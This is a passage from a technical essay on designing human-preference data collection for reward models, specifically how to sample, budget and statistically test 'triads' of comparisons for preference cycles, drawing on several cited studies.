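| 500 | 500 | 140 | 14% | ±1.6 points |
| 900 | 100 | 220 | 22% | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 240 | 24% | No overall estimate |

Splitting the sample evenly between flagged and unflagged triads yields 75% more cycles than sampling them proportionally, and the estimate of the overall rate is just as precise. Sampling 900 flagged triads and 100 unflagged ones nearly doubles the margin of error, because each unflagged triad then represents 80 candidates. If the developer samples only flagged triads, the overall rate could be anything from 5% to 85%.

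Every candidate triad needs some chance of selection, and the developer has to record that chance, because no weighting can recover a rate for triads that could never enter the sample. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tested its models only on strong preferences because people had repeated their slight preferences inconsistently. That is a sensible way to get clean test data, but it removes the pairs where cycles are most likely.

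Besides similar scores, a developer could look for disagreement between earlier annotators, or for AI ratings that favour a different response on each criterion. Slow answers are a less reliable sign of a close comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried response times as a measure of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from 227 crowd workers, and found they were not a useful signal. MultiPref has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 responses, about two per prompt, so it can't supply the triads either.

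Close comparisons also produce more slips, so a targeted sample contains more accidental cycles as well as more sincere ones. The developer should repeat some comparisons from both groups and weight the repeats the same way as the triads. A noise benchmark based mainly on easy pairs would make accidental cycles look sincere.

### How many triads an estimate needs

For a random sample, the number of triads depends on the expected cycle rate c and the margin of error m:

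triads = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

Measuring a rate of about 8% to within 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1,257 triads. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or 5,027.

The formula assumes that the triads are independent, but several triads from one annotator are not. A careless annotator will produce cycles in many of them and a careful one in few. If each annotator judges k triads, and r is the correlation between two triads from the same person, the developer has to multiply the number by

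1 + (k − 1) × r

The table assumes a correlation of 0.05. The earlier example, with four careful annotators for every careless one, had the same overall rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.057.

| Triads per annotator | Multiplier | Triads needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,257 | 1,257 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,509 | 302 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,823 | 183 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,452 | 123 |

Ten triads per person is a reasonable compromise if recruiting and training annotators is expensive. A developer who already employs a thousand annotators should give each one fewer triads.

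Some triads will also be lost. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. If a triad project lost the same share of its judgements one comparison at a time, only 60% of its triads would still have all three answers, compared with 84% if it lost whole annotators. Replacing a missing answer is therefore better than dropping it, as long as the same annotator is still available.

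*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset that already has this design on a smaller scale. In it, 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. Each lawyer alternated between scoring three documents against a list of criteria on one task and comparing all three pairs of three documents on the next. The 1,530 comparisons form about 510 closed triads, an average of ten per lawyer. With a cycle rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.05, they would give a margin of ±2.8 points.

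A cycle rate from these data would add to the little we know about people. The lawyers preferred the document that was meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. If every choice were an independent draw at that rate, 22% of triads would be cycles, whereas there would be none if the lawyers had different but consistent rankings. The cycle rate would need careful interpretation, because the lawyers judged the three pairs of a task one after another and may have remembered their earlier choices. The documents were also unusual, since the researchers had instructed a single model to write them at three levels of quality. The data contain no exact repeats, so there is no noise benchmark to compare the cycle rate with.

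### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer plans to collect 100,000 comparisons, normally one pair per prompt. They expect a cycle rate of about 8% and give each annotator ten triads. They ask the third question only when the first two answers form a chain, so each triad takes 2.39 questions on average. They also want to measure repeat agreement, which they expect to be about 80%, to within 3 percentage points. The same formula, with 0.8 × 0.2 in place of c(1 − c), gives 683 repeats.

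| Use | Comparisons | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,823 triads | 4,351 | 1,823 |
| Repeated comparisons | 683 | None added |
| Ordinary pairs | 94,966 | 94,966 |
| Total | 100,000 | 96,789 |

Triads and repeats together take up about 5% of the budget. Most of this isn't extra, because the triad comparisons can still train the reward model. Repeats from the same annotator are also correlated, which could raise the number needed from 683 to about 800, but the total would still be close to 5%.

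Asking the third question only conditionally saves just 1,118 comparisons, slightly over 1% of the budget. Asking all three questions in every triad is probably worth the extra comparisons, because the conditional rule loses useful training data and makes slips harder to measure.

Suppose the developer observes a cycle rate of 16% and repeat agreement of 76%, which gives a noise benchmark of 12%. The standard error is 1.03 points for the cycle rate, 0.82 points for the benchmark, and 1.32 points for the difference. The excess of 4 points is about three standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance. This conclusion assumes that annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on all three pairs.

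If slips are equally likely on every comparison, the share of sincere cycles is larger than 4%. Repeat agreement of 76% corresponds to a slip rate of 14%. At that rate, an annotator with a cyclic preference records a cycle 64% of the time, and one with a ranking does so 12% of the time. Each percentage point of sincere cycles therefore adds 0.52 points to the recorded cycle rate, so an excess of 4 points means about 7.7% of triads are sincere cycles. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be from about 3% to 13%.

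A smaller excess would be easy to miss. If the true cycle rate were 14% and the benchmark 12%, the difference would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly three times as many triads and repeats. If the results matched the planning figures exactly, there would be no excess to detect, because the expected cycle rate of 8% is below the 10% benchmark implied by 80% repeat agreement.

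### Reading time and price

Counting comparisons leaves out how much annotators have to read. A closed triad has one prompt and three responses, while three unrelated pairs have three prompts and six responses. With 100-word prompts and 300-word responses, the triad has 1,000 words and the pairs have 2,100. At 240 words a minute, the triad takes about four minutes to read and the pairs take almost nine.

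The developer gets the full saving only if the annotator remembers each response from one comparison to the next. Spacing the comparisons out makes it harder for her to remember her choices, but it also makes her forget the text. If she has to reread everything, the triad takes as long as three unrelated pairs of the same length. The developer still generates three responses instead of six, but generation is usually the cheapest part of the process.

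How long a comparison takes depends heavily on the material. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that speed, the 5,034 comparisons for triads and repeats would take about 161 hours. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about 7 minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long responses to deliberately difficult questions. At that speed, the same 5,034 comparisons would take about 586 hours.

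Two minutes is surprisingly fast for legal documents. One likely reason is that the lawyers judged all three pairs in a row, so they had already read both documents in the last pair. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may also have relied on shortcuts such as choosing the longer document, which would also rule out cycles. Length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents.

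Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour if a data company had recruited them and $1,000 an hour if they worked at a partner law firm, although many of them volunteered. At these rates, a comparison of median length is worth $4 or $32, and 5,034 comparisons would be worth about $20,000 or $161,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because a few very slow comparisons raise the average but not the median. But the developer would pay for nearly all of this time anyway, since the triads replace ordinary pairs. The repeats are the only comparisons that add little new training data, and at $4 each they would cost about $2,700.

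### The loss of prompt variety

The triads also reduce the number of prompts the dataset covers. In the budget above, that number falls by 3.2%, from 100,000 to 96,789. If every comparison belonged to a triad with all three questions, the dataset would cover only 33,333 prompts.

Training on fewer prompts does not necessarily make a model worse. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of annotation, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. However, it used rankings of the responses instead of separate comparisons, and it measured the improvement with automatic reward scores.

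The arrangement of comparisons can matter even when their number stays the same. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of generating the responses for each prompt. A model either wrote every response independently or wrote responses that branched off from shared beginnings, like a tree. GPT-4 then labelled about 20,000 pairs of each kind for each of three tasks. Chatbots trained with the tree-based reward models won 65% of contests on average against chatbots trained with the other reward models (74% for general conversation, 63% for maths problems and 58% for summaries of dialogues).

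Their explanation treats a reward model as a network of responses. Some links are comparisons in the data, and others are similarities between responses that the model has already learned. To judge two responses that nobody has compared, the model must follow a path of links, and every link adds uncertainty. The arrangement of the data affects how uncertain these paths are. In theory, the tree has an advantage when the task is varied and comparisons are scarce.

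This experiment doesn't settle whether triads are good training data, because both arrangements used several responses per prompt and there was no test of the effect of having fewer prompts. Qiu and colleagues also did not check whether GPT-4's choices formed cycles. Their results mainly show that a developer should not assume 100,000 comparisons are equally useful in any arrangement. Losing 3.2% of prompts probably has a small effect, whether positive or negative.

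Trees could reduce the amount of text annotators have to read for each triad. Excluding the shared beginnings, which annotators could skip, the responses in the tree are 21% shorter on average than the independent ones. A developer could create the third response in a triad by branching off from an existing one. But responses with the same opening are more alike than ordinary responses and should produce more cycles, so these triads would be better for finding examples of cycles than for estimating their overall rate.

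### Putting scarce comparisons on one loop

Research on choices between products, teams and other options can also help in choosing which pairs to compare. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) studies an axiom under which adding an option to a menu does not change the relative chances of choosing the options already on it. For choices between two options, the axiom amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula.

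They prove lower limits on the number of choices a test needs. Below the limit, any test, however clever, will do badly against some violation of the axiom. The limit depends on which menus the test has to cover:

| Menus to cover, with n options | How the minimum number of choices grows |
|---|---|
| Every possible menu | Exponentially with n |
| Every pair | In proportion to n |
| One loop of pairs through all the options | Does not grow with n |

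Testing every menu is impractical for more than a few options, because there are too many ways to violate the axiom and a violation may affect only one menu. Testing fewer menus reduces the number of violations to look for.

Seshadri and Ugander recommend that a researcher with few samples compare the options in a loop, A with B, B with C and so on, until the last option is compared with A. With 20 options and 600 comparisons, covering all 190 pairs gives each pair about three comparisons, while a loop of 20 pairs gives each 30. The researcher can therefore be more confident in a violation found on the loop. If none is found, there may still be violations elsewhere, and the researcher can try other pairs.

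The mathematics supports this advice only indirectly. A low limit means an efficient test may be possible, but Seshadri and Ugander do not provide one. Their formula for the loop implies that the limit falls as options are added, which they attribute to a weakness in their proof. Makur and Singh later built a test of the Bradley-Terry formula. When it covers every pair, the amount of data it needs grows at the same rate as the limit.

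A loop through three responses includes every pair, so for triads the advice amounts to collecting all three comparisons. Longer loops work only if each pair has many answers. With one answer per pair, a loop is a cycle only if every answer points the same way around it. An annotator who flips a coin produces a cycle in 25% of triads and 12.5% of loops of four, but in only one of 524,288 loops of 20. A loop of 20 would probably also miss an annotator's sincere cycle among three of the responses, since it never includes all three pairs. A developer who can ask each question only once should therefore keep the loops as short as possible.

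### Letting earlier answers choose the next pair

Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, use the answers so far to decide what to ask next. They test weak stochastic transitivity and limit the risk of error in both directions, so the test should rarely miss a violation or report one that doesn't exist. Their most refined version works like this:

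1. Keep a tally for every pair. Once the winner's share is far enough above 50%, treat the pair as decided.
2. Set aside any undecided pair that is negligible, which means that every other option has either beaten both of its members or lost to both.
3. Draw the next pair at random from the undecided pairs that remain.
4. Stop and report a violation as soon as the decided pairs contain a cycle. Stop and report transitivity as soon as no outcome of the undecided pairs could create one.

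With three responses, the comparison between A and C can be skipped if well-established majorities prefer B to both or both to B, because no cycle is then possible. The same reasoning applies to single answers, where the third question is needed only after a chain. The saving shrinks as responses are added. Confirming transitivity takes at least two of the three pairs among three responses, but at least 25 of the 28 pairs among eight. A violation can be found after far fewer comparisons, because three decided pairs are enough to form a cycle.

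The number of comparisons needed is much larger than the number of pairs. In simulations where every winner's long-run share was above 55%, a simpler version that had to decide every pair needed an average of 5,540 comparisons for four options with transitive preferences and 52,214 for eight. A version that stopped as soon as the result was clear needed fewer, and when preferences were cyclic, the number it needed mostly fell as options were added. The simulations gave both versions pairs at random, so choosing pairs as in steps 2 and 3 should further reduce the number of comparisons.

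Haddenhorst and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed number of answers per pair, which makes the cost easy to calculate. If every winner's share exceeds 50% by more than h, and the risk of error should be at most ε, the number is

answers per pair = ln(number of pairs / ε) / (2h²)

For three responses, if the winner of each pair is preferred more than 60% of the time and the risk of error is set at 5%, this gives 205 answers per pair, or 615 per triad. The whole budget of 100,000 comparisons would cover 162 triads.

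Both papers assume that a researcher can ask the same question many times and get independent answers with unchanging probabilities. A human annotator can't give such answers about long texts, because she will remember her earlier choices and may change her mind. Asking 205 different people once each avoids the memory problem, but it tests the majority's choices instead of any individual's.

An AI judge comes much closer to meeting these assumptions, provided that the developer randomises the order of the responses, uses the same model version throughout and lets the judge's answers vary. If the judge always gave its most likely answer, 205 answers to the same question would contain little more information than one.
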